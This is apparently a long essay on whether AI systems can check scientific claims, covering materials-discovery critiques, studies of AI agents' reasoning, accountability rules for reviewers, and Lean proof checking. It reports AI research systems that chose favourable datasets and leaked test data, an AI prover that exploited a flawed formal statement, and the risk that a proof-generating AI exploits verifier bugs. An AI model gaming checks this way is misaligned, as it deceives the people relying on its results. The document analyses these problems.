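| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | A magnesium nickel oxide |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | An oxide of magnesium, nickel and titanium |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | A magnesium titanium phosphate |

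The most common problem is that similar elements in real crystals often occupy the same positions at random, whereas the database that supplied A-Lab's targets predicts structures in which each element has its own set of positions. If the elements mixed, A-Lab's product was probably a compound that chemists had known for years. Five of the "new" materials were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. Order can add peaks to an X-ray pattern or change their heights, so a specialist would look for those signs before calling the material new. But in some of A-Lab's targets, the elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the patterns could not have shown whether the crystal was ordered.

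According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, conceded that a person could fit these patterns better than the software had. In 2026 his team published a correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*) after reanalysing the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The team confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of the targets.

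The critics were therefore right about novelty, which had made the paper exciting, but the number of successes still depends on what counts as one. They worked from images of the patterns in the paper's supplement and never handled a sample, so this case is evidence that knowledge helps in checking claims, but not that a body is needed. The original mistake was not the software's alone, since the paper had 16 human authors and had passed peer review at *Nature*.

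### Crystals that chemists did not believe

Chemists also examined GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for predicting crystals, which had proposed 2.2 million structures and listed almost 400,000 as stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked through the first 250 entries in one of its databases and ten random entries in a larger one. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

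One entry was a fluoride with 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, far more than the metals could bind, so the predicted crystal was full of separate fluorine molecules. Many entries gave separate positions to rare-earth metals so alike that they would almost certainly mix. Others contained actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Ten entries picked at random all matched known types of structure, usually with lower symmetry because the system had put similar elements in separate positions. A new combination of elements in a familiar structure can still be a new compound, and Cheetham and Seshadri called one of the ten matches impressive.

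Cheetham and Seshadri's objections came from long experience, but a computer could have made several of the same checks. About 42,000 entries, or 11 per cent of the larger database, contain highly radioactive elements, and a simple filter could have removed them. They also showed that the predicted crystals had very different symmetries from known ones, which a program could have found by counting. Chemists had already written down much of this knowledge, but nobody had built it into the system.

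Di Gianluca and colleagues have since tested how far such knowledge can be automated. They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the elements together. Only eight formed, either in the predicted structure or in another ordered arrangement of the same elements. Three of the eight had already been reported in older literature, which the team had not searched thoroughly enough at first, so people also mistake old materials for new ones.

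The team then looked for a way to predict the results, partly using a neural network that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely elements are to share positions. None of the 14 compounds with a probability above 50 per cent formed as predicted. Eleven compounds had a probability below 20 per cent, were stable according to one of the databases, and had a structure that stayed intact in a simulation of its vibrations. Eight of these formed as predicted, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria need testing on new compounds. Still, a model can now make a rough judgment about disorder, which A-Lab and GNoME had needed human critics to make.

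### The customs of a field

Specialists also know what their colleagues expect of a paper. Ignorance of these customs was the most common weakness that Kim and colleagues found in AI reviewers, as in the complaint about details that physicists at CERN keep to themselves. The reviewers' criticisms of this kind were usually accurate by general scientific standards, but they rated the problems as more serious than specialists would. Physicists learn how much such problems matter from colleagues, seminars and reviews of earlier papers, so this knowledge depends more on membership of the field than on skill with instruments.

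The models had some specialist knowledge. The scientists who rated the reviews praised their technical depth in 27 comments, for example when a model recognised that a term the authors used implied something they had not shown. The models seem to have learned what a field's terms mean better than how its members judge one another's work.

A field's customs are not always good, however. Psychologists long treated small samples as normal, and a reviewer who complained about them would have been right. As Longino argued, outsiders may question assumptions that everyone in a field shares. An editor who learns from a specialist what is usual still has to ask whether it is good enough.

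Kim and colleagues have also released a reviewing tool that considers a paper's stated limitations when judging how serious a problem is. Authors can dispute a criticism, and the model then defends or withdraws it. They can use this to explain their field's customs, though they would have an interest in describing a bad habit as a custom.

### Going where the evidence points

Laboratory work also gives people practice at being wrong, because experiments often fail. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied whether AI agents revise their conclusions when evidence contradicts them, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas of science. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and observing the colours and solids that formed.

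The researchers had a language model label each step in a sample of the runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a revised belief. In 68 per cent of these runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 per cent, it proposed a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent. Changing the software around the model made little difference, so Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that developers would have to train the models to reason better.

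Agents ignored evidence most often in routine procedures (82 per cent) and less often where they had to form hypotheses (60 per cent). These figures are hard to compare with human behaviour, because no people did the same tasks. The models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are also well behind today's.

Newer models have a related weakness. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked agents 18 multiple-choice questions about data on gene activity in individual cells. Agents using Claude models, including Opus 5.5, answered 95 per cent correctly with the data and 83 per cent correctly without it. When Zhang and Li altered the data to support a different answer, the agents followed the new evidence in only 61 per cent of runs. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but in most of the runs where the agents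 kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced the names of the genes with codes. The agents then followed the altered data 93 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent. They could analyse the data but had been relying on what they already knew about the genes. A model with this habit could approve a paper that reached the expected conclusion even if its data contradicted that conclusion. Human reviewers who favour results that fit their theories make a similar mistake, but an editor can more easily hide the names of genes or materials from a model than from a specialist.

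The software around a model may also help more than Ríos-García and colleagues found. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that agents that only planned their work did not explicitly revise their beliefs, but a protocol linking every change of belief to evidence made them do so. An agent could still record a reason that had not influenced it, so the protocol should also be tested with altered data.

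### Failed experiments and robots

In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on almost 4,000 reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures. They then used it to choose conditions for making new vanadium selenites, a family of crystals. The model's choices succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for choices based on the chemists' own experience. The study covered one family of compounds in one laboratory, and it tested choosing experiments, not checking papers. But it is good evidence that some laboratory knowledge can be learned from chemists' unpublished records, without hands-on experience.

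AI systems can also get results from physical experiments. King describes a robot called Adam that studied yeast genes in the 2000s by choosing experiments, carrying them out and updating the probabilities of competing hypotheses. A-Lab has also continued to run reactions. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes 1,035 of them, of which 1,000 gave usable results. Software identified the products, a step that Leeman and colleagues had found unreliable, and human experts then evaluated its work.

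*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a newer version that works in a sealed, air-free enclosure and has an AI agent plan experiments on lithium halide conductors. These belong to the same broad class of materials as Bisht and colleagues' example, so an AI system can now propose a battery material and receive a measurement that proves it wrong. Bisht and colleagues say that current agents have no way to use physical results to correct the computer models behind their predictions. Automated laboratories at least let agents use those results to choose the next experiment. However, a robot can learn only from what its instruments record. A chemist may notice that a powder has become damp or changed colour, but a robot can detect this only if someone has thought to install the right sensor.

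Most human reviewers get no physical feedback either, because journals send them only a manuscript. They can draw on memories of their own experiments, but a referee who has measured halides may never have made a sulfide, and a professor who reviews often may not have worked at a bench for years. Human reviewers also missed most of the errors in the BMJ's tests, though many of them presumably had practical experience.

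### What more data would change

Collins later sorted unwritten knowledge by why it stays unwritten. People could write some of it down but don't, because they want to keep it secret, assume that others know it, or don't realise that it matters. New data would help most with this kind of knowledge, as Raccuglia's notebooks did. Training on more published papers would not help, since Bisht and colleagues note that publication filters out failures. They propose that journals accept negative results, that laboratories film procedures and have experienced researchers annotate them, and that AI systems register every hypothesis before testing it. Scientists have little reason to spend time documenting failures, but automated laboratories could record theirs routinely.

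Other knowledge is physical skill, such as knowing how hard to grind a powder. Checkers probably need this kind least, because they can leave the grinding to others. They do need to know how bad grinding affects a measurement, but that can be written down.

Collins thought that machines would have most difficulty with knowledge that belongs to a community, which people acquire by taking part in it. A field's standards change as scientists argue about them, so a model trained on past papers may apply outdated ones. Published referees' reports would help, and Bisht and colleagues recommend them as training data for scientific judgment. But a model would still have to keep up with discussions that scientists often have in corridors and never write down.

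Training on more data might even make models worse at following unexpected evidence. Zhang and Li warn that as models learn more, their accuracy may increasingly reflect what they know rather than what they can infer from the data in front of them. A model that had read every published conductivity value might be slow to accept a real measurement far outside the usual range. Editors could test for this by altering a paper's data so that they no longer support its conclusion and seeing whether the AI reviewer notices. They could give the same paper to specialists, whose experience ought to help most in this kind of test.

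## Who answers for a wrong judgment

However well models and specialists spot altered data, both will sometimes approve a false claim. Suppose a referee recommends the paper on the new lithium conductor, a battery company builds on it, and the material turns out to conduct a quarter as well as reported. Accountability could help in two ways. A referee who has to answer for mistakes may check more carefully, which would be an epistemic advantage. Once a mistake is found, someone has to explain it, repair the damage and bear the consequences, which is an institutional advantage. One advantage can exist without the other. A referee may check carefully without fearing punishment, and a company may bear the consequences of a mistake although nobody there read the paper.

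### Authors answer for their papers

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. The committee's *Use of AI by Authors* makes people responsible for everything they submit. They may not name an AI tool as an author, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. They must also disclose how they used AI, and hiding it may count as misconduct.

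The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, had already taken the same view. COPE (2023) added the legal reason that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. COPE holds authors fully responsible even for the parts of a paper that a tool produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted this statement (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

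Under the fourth edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, published in October 2026, both researchers who use AI and their institutions remain accountable. If a researcher has retired or moved abroad, the university can still investigate and correct the record. The guidelines are not binding, and the law and the rules of funders and journals take precedence over them.

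Misconduct procedures have more force. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees research that the Public Health Service funds, including work paid for by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It published guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, ORI created no new kind of misconduct and kept its existing standard. An institution or the health department has to show three things:

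- The conduct departed significantly from what the researcher's field accepts.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the allegation more likely than not.

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) lets institutions decide which practices a field accepts, but tells them not to base a misconduct finding on an AI detector alone. Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* adds that researchers have to verify their results, and that disclosing AI use does not protect them if the use was improper. NIH can act separately, for example by ending a grant.

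Suppose a chemist lets an AI agent analyse impedance spectra, and the agent fills a gap with invented data. The federal regulations on research misconduct define recklessness as indifference to a known risk, so a chemist who knew that agents sometimes invent data and published without checking could be guilty of misconduct. A chemist who checked properly and still missed the invented data made an honest error, which is not misconduct.

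Misconduct procedures can punish the person who made a false claim, but hardly ever the referee who judged it sound. The federal definition of misconduct does cover reviewing research, so a referee who stole an idea from a manuscript could be guilty of plagiarism. But a referee who recommends a false paper after a careless reading has not fabricated, falsified or plagiarised anything.

### Rules for reviewers

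Most of the rules for reviewers concern whether they may use AI, and barely cover what happens if they are wrong. The strictest come from funders. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, published in March 2026, bars grant reviewers from using AI to summarise a proposal instead of reading it, or to assess its merit in any way. This applies even to a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer, so the rule is not only about confidentiality. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or search for background information, provided they do not give any of the proposal to an external tool.

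The ERC regards assessing merit as a human responsibility, however accurate the tool. Its rule ensures that a person forms the judgment, but makes that judgment somewhat less accurate. Reviewers may not ask a model, even a private one, whether the applicant's statistics suit the design, although models now find mismatches of this kind more reliably than most people do.

NIH bars its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidentiality. The Australian Research Council's revised policy on generative AI covers applicants, assessors and the organisations that administer its grants, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*.

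According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now is the time for AI in peer review* (2026), some journals let reviewers make limited use of AI, others prohibit it, and many have no clear rule. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission, disclose any use of AI, and make sure that what it wrote is valid. It lists no penalty for a reviewer who fails to do so. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* still forbids reviewers to use AI at all. One reason is that the journal cannot tell which model a reviewer has used or whether it kept the manuscript private. For the same reason, the journal would find it hard to catch a reviewer who ignored the ban.

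Editors have always answered for what they accept, but the new AI rules add little about this. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* holds editors responsible for the accuracy of podcasts and patient summaries that a journal makes with AI. It does not mention who answers if an AI reviewer's report led an editor to accept a false paper.

### Who signs an AI proof

AI companies now publish mathematics produced by their models, but they sign it differently. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for people. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, retelling a report in *Science*, describes AI, rather than OpenAI, as the sole author of the hundreds of papers the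 company published in one month. In both accounts, the papers carry no person's name.

Naming a company gives people someone to hold responsible. A company is a legal entity, which answers COPE's legal objection. It can issue a correction, and it has money and a reputation to lose. For example, Jackson and colleagues mention a mathematician who alleged that OpenAI may have exploited his group's work when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. OpenAI denied the allegation. But readers can't learn from a company's name who there, if anyone, understands the proof.

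Anthropic's choice to put only Claude's name on the paper tells readers where the reasoning came from but leaves responsibility unclear. Claude can answer questions about the proof, perhaps better than anyone at the company, but nobody can sue it, and it loses nothing if the proof is wrong. In practice Anthropic would have to answer for the paper, since it ran the model and published the result, but readers could easily overlook this.

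A byline gives credit and shows who is responsible, and journals could separate the two. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed that medical journals replace authors with "contributors", who state what they did, and "guarantors", who vouch for the whole work. The bioethicist Brian Earp, quoted in Prothom Alo, similarly suggests that AI papers have a "certifying author" who checks and confirms the final result. A paper could then credit Claude with a proof and name a person who answers for it. OpenAI might not object, since it claims no academic credit for its papers and has asked scientists to help review and understand them.

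David Resnik, a bioethicist at one of the NIH institutes, would set a stricter rule. He thinks people cannot take moral responsibility for something they don't understand, and that nobody should publish AI work that people cannot understand. Several mathematicians said they could not follow many of OpenAI's proofs, so Resnik's rule would have kept them unpublished. That seems too strict. A company can responsibly publish a result that nobody yet understands if it says so plainly, as Heidari and Mohseni recommend, and explains how it checked the result.

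Levy (2025), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that an AI system cannot answer for a paper but denies that authors have to. Hardwig's 99 physicists were all authors. Many could not have explained the whole paper, but each could have explained some part of the work, and faking that part could have ended their career. Claude could also explain part of the work, but it has no career that faking the work could end.

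### How often people pay for their mistakes

Accountability can make people careful only if they expect to be caught, and researchers who cheat have little reason to expect that. Daniele Fanelli (2009) combined surveys in which about 2 per cent of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. Ferric Fang and colleagues (2013) counted 228 people whom the US Office of Research Integrity had found guilty of misconduct since 1994, or about a dozen a year. NIH supports roughly 300,000 researchers, and 2 per cent of them would be 6,000. The comparison is crude, because the surveys covered other countries and whole careers, but the gap is very large.

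The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) catches few researchers, but the consequences for them are severe. Andrew Stern and colleagues (2014) found that the number of papers researchers published fell by a median of 92 per cent after a finding against them.

Reviewers are even harder to hold to account, because few of them sign their reports. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues report that only 5.6 per cent of reviewers signed at one ecology journal that gives them the choice. Usually only the editor knows who recommended a paper that turned out to be false.

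Nobody seems to count how many reviewers journals have punished, and the best-known cases involve abuse rather than carelessness. In 2019 the editors of *Bioinformatics* described banning a reviewer who had asked authors to add about 35 citations per review, around 90 per cent of them to his own papers. The mass rejections at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 were a punishment for reviewers who had used AI. A reviewer who obeyed that rule but praised a false result would not have been punished.

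A rough calculation shows how little the fear of punishment can do. Suppose a paper has a serious flaw, and five extra hours of work would cut the chance that the referee misses it from 50 to 30 per cent. Suppose also that someone later exposes one missed flaw in 20, and that the referee gets the blame in one of every 100 of those cases. The extra work then reduces the referee's risk of blame by

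0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Even if being blamed took up 2,000 hours of the referee's time, about a year's work, the five hours of checking would save an average of 12 minutes. Referees who check carefully must have other reasons, such as conscience, interest in the work or a wish to impress the editor.

Medical journals have tried the obvious remedy of making referees easier to identify. In a trial at the BMJ, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) sent each paper to two reviewers and randomly chose which one would be identified to the authors. The identified reviewers wrote reports of about the same quality, but 35 per cent of those asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23 per cent of those who would remain anonymous. A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* (2000) found that signed reviews were somewhat better and more courteous, but that reviewers who signed were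 also more likely to recommend publication. Being identified gives referees a reason to be kind, which does not help them find errors.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability and found that it makes people think harder only under particular conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will need to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. An editor who asked referees to explain their favourable reports as well as their objections would come close to meeting these conditions. Asking for these explanations would probably do more to encourage careful checking than the threat of punishment.

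### What can happen to a model and its owner

An AI model can't be fined and has no career to damage. ERR News' *Using AI to evaluate research funding applications could affect entire system* reports a dispute in Estonia, where the national research council plans to test AI for evaluating grant applications. Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, points out that human experts answer personally for their assessments, declare conflicts of interest and risk their reputations. She adds that if AI influenced a decision, it could be harder to establish whether the decision was justified and lawful, and so harder to challenge it.

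Moora's second point is stronger than her first. An applicant who loses a grant appeals to the council, not to the expert who advised it, and could still do so if the council had consulted a model. But the appeal is of little use if the council cannot give the reasons for its decision. Whether it consulted a model or a human expert, the council would have to show that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the decision.

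The company that owns a model can lose customers over the model's mistakes. Suppose its model reviews 20,000 papers a year, a tenth of them have a serious flaw, and the model misses 30 per cent of those flaws, or 600 in total. If one in 20 of these misses is exposed, the company faces 30 public mistakes a year, all traceable to its product. It therefore has a stronger commercial reason to reduce errors than any single referee does. But this incentive works only if journals track what the model missed and can switch to a competitor.

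The law also holds companies responsible for the AI they use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given the passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A journal would probably also fail if it tried to blame its AI reviewer for a wrong judgment.

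The law gives readers little protection against published errors. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled that a publisher was not liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its mushroom guide, because it had no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it published. Journals have therefore run little legal risk when human referees make mistakes, and would probably run little if AI referees made them.

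Claims against developers face other obstacles. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects. It covers injuries and damage to private property but not ordinary business losses. A passenger hurt in a battery fire might have a claim, most likely against the carmaker, but a carmaker that recalled its cars after trusting a false paper could not use the directive to recover the cost. Journals could protect themselves better by contract, for example by requiring the developer of an AI reviewer to report known weaknesses and pay for rechecking papers.

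### Responsibility maps and recorded workflows

European rules already require developers to decide who inside the company answers for certain risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the code must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code concerns "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm, so it does not cover a referee's mistaken report.

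Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes something similar for research. Papers would state what AI did and which person was responsible for verifying each contribution. For the lithium conductor, such a map might look like this:

| What the AI did | Who answers for it | What that person should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the impedance spectra | The chemist who measured them | The raw data, and why this circuit suits them |
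| Wrote the analysis code | The colleague who ran it | Tests on data with a known answer |
| Reviewed the manuscript | The journal's editor | Which criticisms the editor checked, and the reasons for accepting the paper |

Mo argues that scientists accept one another's imperfect explanations because unreliable people lose their reputations, cheats face sanctions and colleagues can ask further questions. These safeguards don't work well on an AI agent, because its answers may not reflect how it reached a result and it faces no consequences for bad answers. Mo would therefore combine the map with research software that logs prompts, outputs and decisions as the work proceeds and links each conclusion to its data. People would fully review the most important claims and inspect samples of the rest. King also wants AI scientists to keep complete records of where their results came from.

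Logs can reveal problems that are not visible in a paper. Mo cites a study of two systems that carry out research and write papers. The study found that the systems had chosen favourable datasets and let test data leak into training. The researchers needed the logs and the code to find these problems, which anyone reading only the finished papers could easily have missed.

Mo calls these records a technical substitute for social accountability, which is too strong. They can replace some of the questioning, and may do it better because people forget what they did, but sanctions still require someone who reads the log and has the power to act. An agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight also leaves a longer log than anyone will read. Because a model's explanations may not match its reasoning, the most useful entries are the files it opened, the code it ran and the results it obtained.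 Mo also acknowledges that detailed logs cost money to store and can threaten privacy.

Records would help most with correcting past mistakes. If a journal learned that its AI reviewer never detects when authors measured a pellet before its final pressing, it could find and recheck every paper on ion conductors that the model had reviewed. Nobody could do this for a human referee who had misunderstood the same point for ten years, because the referee's anonymous reports would be spread over many journals.

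Many institutions would first need to record how their reviewers use AI. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to keep better records of how outside experts use AI when they assess projects for EU funding (*Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026).

### Signing without checking

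A responsibility map is of little use if the people named on it have not done the work, and this can happen without any AI. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients, reporting that those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug within days. Outside scientists noticed implausible figures, and 13 days after publication three of the four authors retracted the paper. The data had come from a company run by the fourth author, which would not hand over the full dataset for an independent audit. The lead author apologised for not doing enough to check the source. *The Lancet* later required that more than one author had seen and verified the data.

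Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, put the condition that this paper failed into a formula. For a scientific claim *g*:

*P*(*g*) = 1 ⇒ *V*(*g*) = 1 and *R*(*g*) ≠ ∅

Nobody may present a claim as well supported unless people have completed the checks it requires and at least one person takes responsibility for it. This rule applies however much of the work AI did. In the *Lancet* case, four people took responsibility for the claim, but the checks should have been counted as incomplete because nobody outside the company had verified the data.

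A laboratory in a hurry could satisfy the formula by requiring very few checks. Stoyanov and Ilieva therefore add that the responsible person must be able to ask for more evidence, correct the work or reject it. Naming someone who lacks these powers is not enough. They expect the responsible person to understand the main evidence and reasoning and be ready to explain, defend or reconsider the claim, but not to repeat every step. This standard is more workable than Resnik's, since researchers have long relied on instruments and colleagues for the details.

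Nominal approval is a particular danger when AI produces work faster than people can examine it. An editor who spends ten minutes on each of 40 AI-reviewed papers works for nearly seven hours but hardly has time to redo one calculation in each. Even an editor with plenty of time may trust the AI too readily, which is called automation bias, but this editor doesn't have enough time to check the papers properly.

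The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash, the person absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The journal appears accountable because it can name and perhaps dismiss the editor, but this brings neither of the benefits of accountability. The next editor will have the same ten minutes, so papers will be checked no better, and the person who has to explain the mistake doesn't know how it happened.

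A journal could find out whether its editors' approval is a meaningful check by asking how often they overrule the AI reviewer, whether they had the data and time to do so, and whether they can explain a decision when an author challenges it months later. An editor who accepted the lithium paper after redoing the calculation and asking an electrochemist about the grain boundaries may turn out to be wrong, but can explain the decision and show that it was not careless. If editors cannot do this because of their workload, the managers who set the workload should answer for the result. The European Commission's principle that institutions share accountability with researchers would support that, but journals would have to adopt it.

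## What is left for people when a computer checks the proof

An editor with ten minutes for each paper could safely leave a machine to check whether a mathematical proof is correct. A proof is correct if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small computer program can test that, whoever wrote the proof and however long it is. So mathematics is the clearest test of what people add as checkers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of several of the most famous theorems in mathematics, some of them new.

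### How a proof assistant works

In a proof assistant, mathematicians write statements and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Here is a short theorem in Lean, the proof assistant behind all the recent results:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
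```

The first three lines state that if *a* and *b* are each twice some whole number, then *a* + *b* is too. The proof after the word "by" takes those two whole numbers, *k* and *m*, and gives *k* + *m* as the number the theorem requires. Omega, one of Lean's automatic procedures, then does the arithmetic. If the author had typed *k* × *m* by mistake, omega would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

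Lean expands these lines into a complete proof in a much simpler language, and the kernel, a small part of the program, checks every step. The kernel treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as an item of that type, so checking a proof is much like checking that a program never receives a word where it needs a number. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Microsoft first developed Lean to verify software.

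Most of Lean can therefore contain mistakes without doing harm. If omega had a bug and produced a faulty argument, the kernel would reject it. An AI system that writes Lean can likewise guess wrong thousands of times, because only a proof that passes the kernel counts.

### What a reader still has to trust

Even a small kernel can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.) The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because the kernel mishandled a certain kind of definition. According to an account by Lean's developers, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix one hour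 after the bug was reported. Days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Programmers have written kernels for Lean in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar could have fooled two kernels at once. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the Collatz bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. An honest mathematician would hardly ever stumble on such a combination, but an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find one. The developers of proof assistants therefore now have to guard against cheating as well as accidents.

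Readers also have to accept the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Lean lists them on request. Normal proofs use at most three, which most mathematicians accept in some form. The first is that two statements that imply each other count as equal. The second is that related objects can be treated as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. The third is that an element can be chosen from any collection that isn't empty.

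*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why readers should look at the list of axioms. It describes a proof of a few lines that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a function for cutting out pieces of text, whose compiled version wrongly returned a whole sentence where the logical definition gave an empty string. The company used both versions to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The bug was outside the kernel, and the list of axioms had a fourth entry showing that the proof relied on the compiler.

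No program can settle whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a mathematician formalizes the theorem that lithium ions can cross the crystal once the share of empty sites passes 30 per cent. The formal definition of a crystal gives the share as a number between 0 and 1, but the mathematician types the threshold as 30. No crystal has a share above 30, so the theorem is true but applies to no crystal. Lean would accept a correct one-line proof, but a battery researcher couldn't use the theorem to predict whether ions will cross a real crystal.

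A formal statement sometimes differs from the claim it is meant to express. Lean makes this mistake easier because it defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can have a meaning its author never intended. The mathematical physicist John Baez describes how Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, seemed to have solved problem 480 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found a trivial proof that exploited an error in the formal statement. A person had to compare that statement with Erdős's original question to notice that Aristotle had not solved the problem.

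Comparing the formal statement with the intended claim takes far less work than reading the proof, because a reader needs to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. A badly stated step in the middle doesn't undermine the conclusion, because Lean has proved the step as written and checked that the conclusion follows.

### Theorems that people had already proved

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it. Two months later, a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof ran to 129 pages. Human checkers caught the error, but checking this famous, long-awaited proof took months of work by some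 of the few people able to do it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version of the proof in 11 days. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and uses only the three standard axioms. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics was not new. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. A program confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, so anyone checking that the AI proved the right theorem has very little to read.

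The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder test. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), nobody had ever read the whole proof. Mathematicians announced it as finished in 1983, but it had a gap that took 1,221 pages to fill in 2004. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* uses the classification to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics.

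In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines, which engineers and mathematicians had produced in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about four years. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most errors in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. But in 34 places the agents had to depart significantly from the published argument.

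The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of a result on which the classification depends. Huxiu reports that a simple group with 58,800 elements is a counterexample to a key claim in the proof. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and closed the gap with a new theorem that built on work Solomon published in 1976. A referee can miss a false step that looks plausible, but someone formalizing the proof will get stuck on it because Lean requires every step to be proved.

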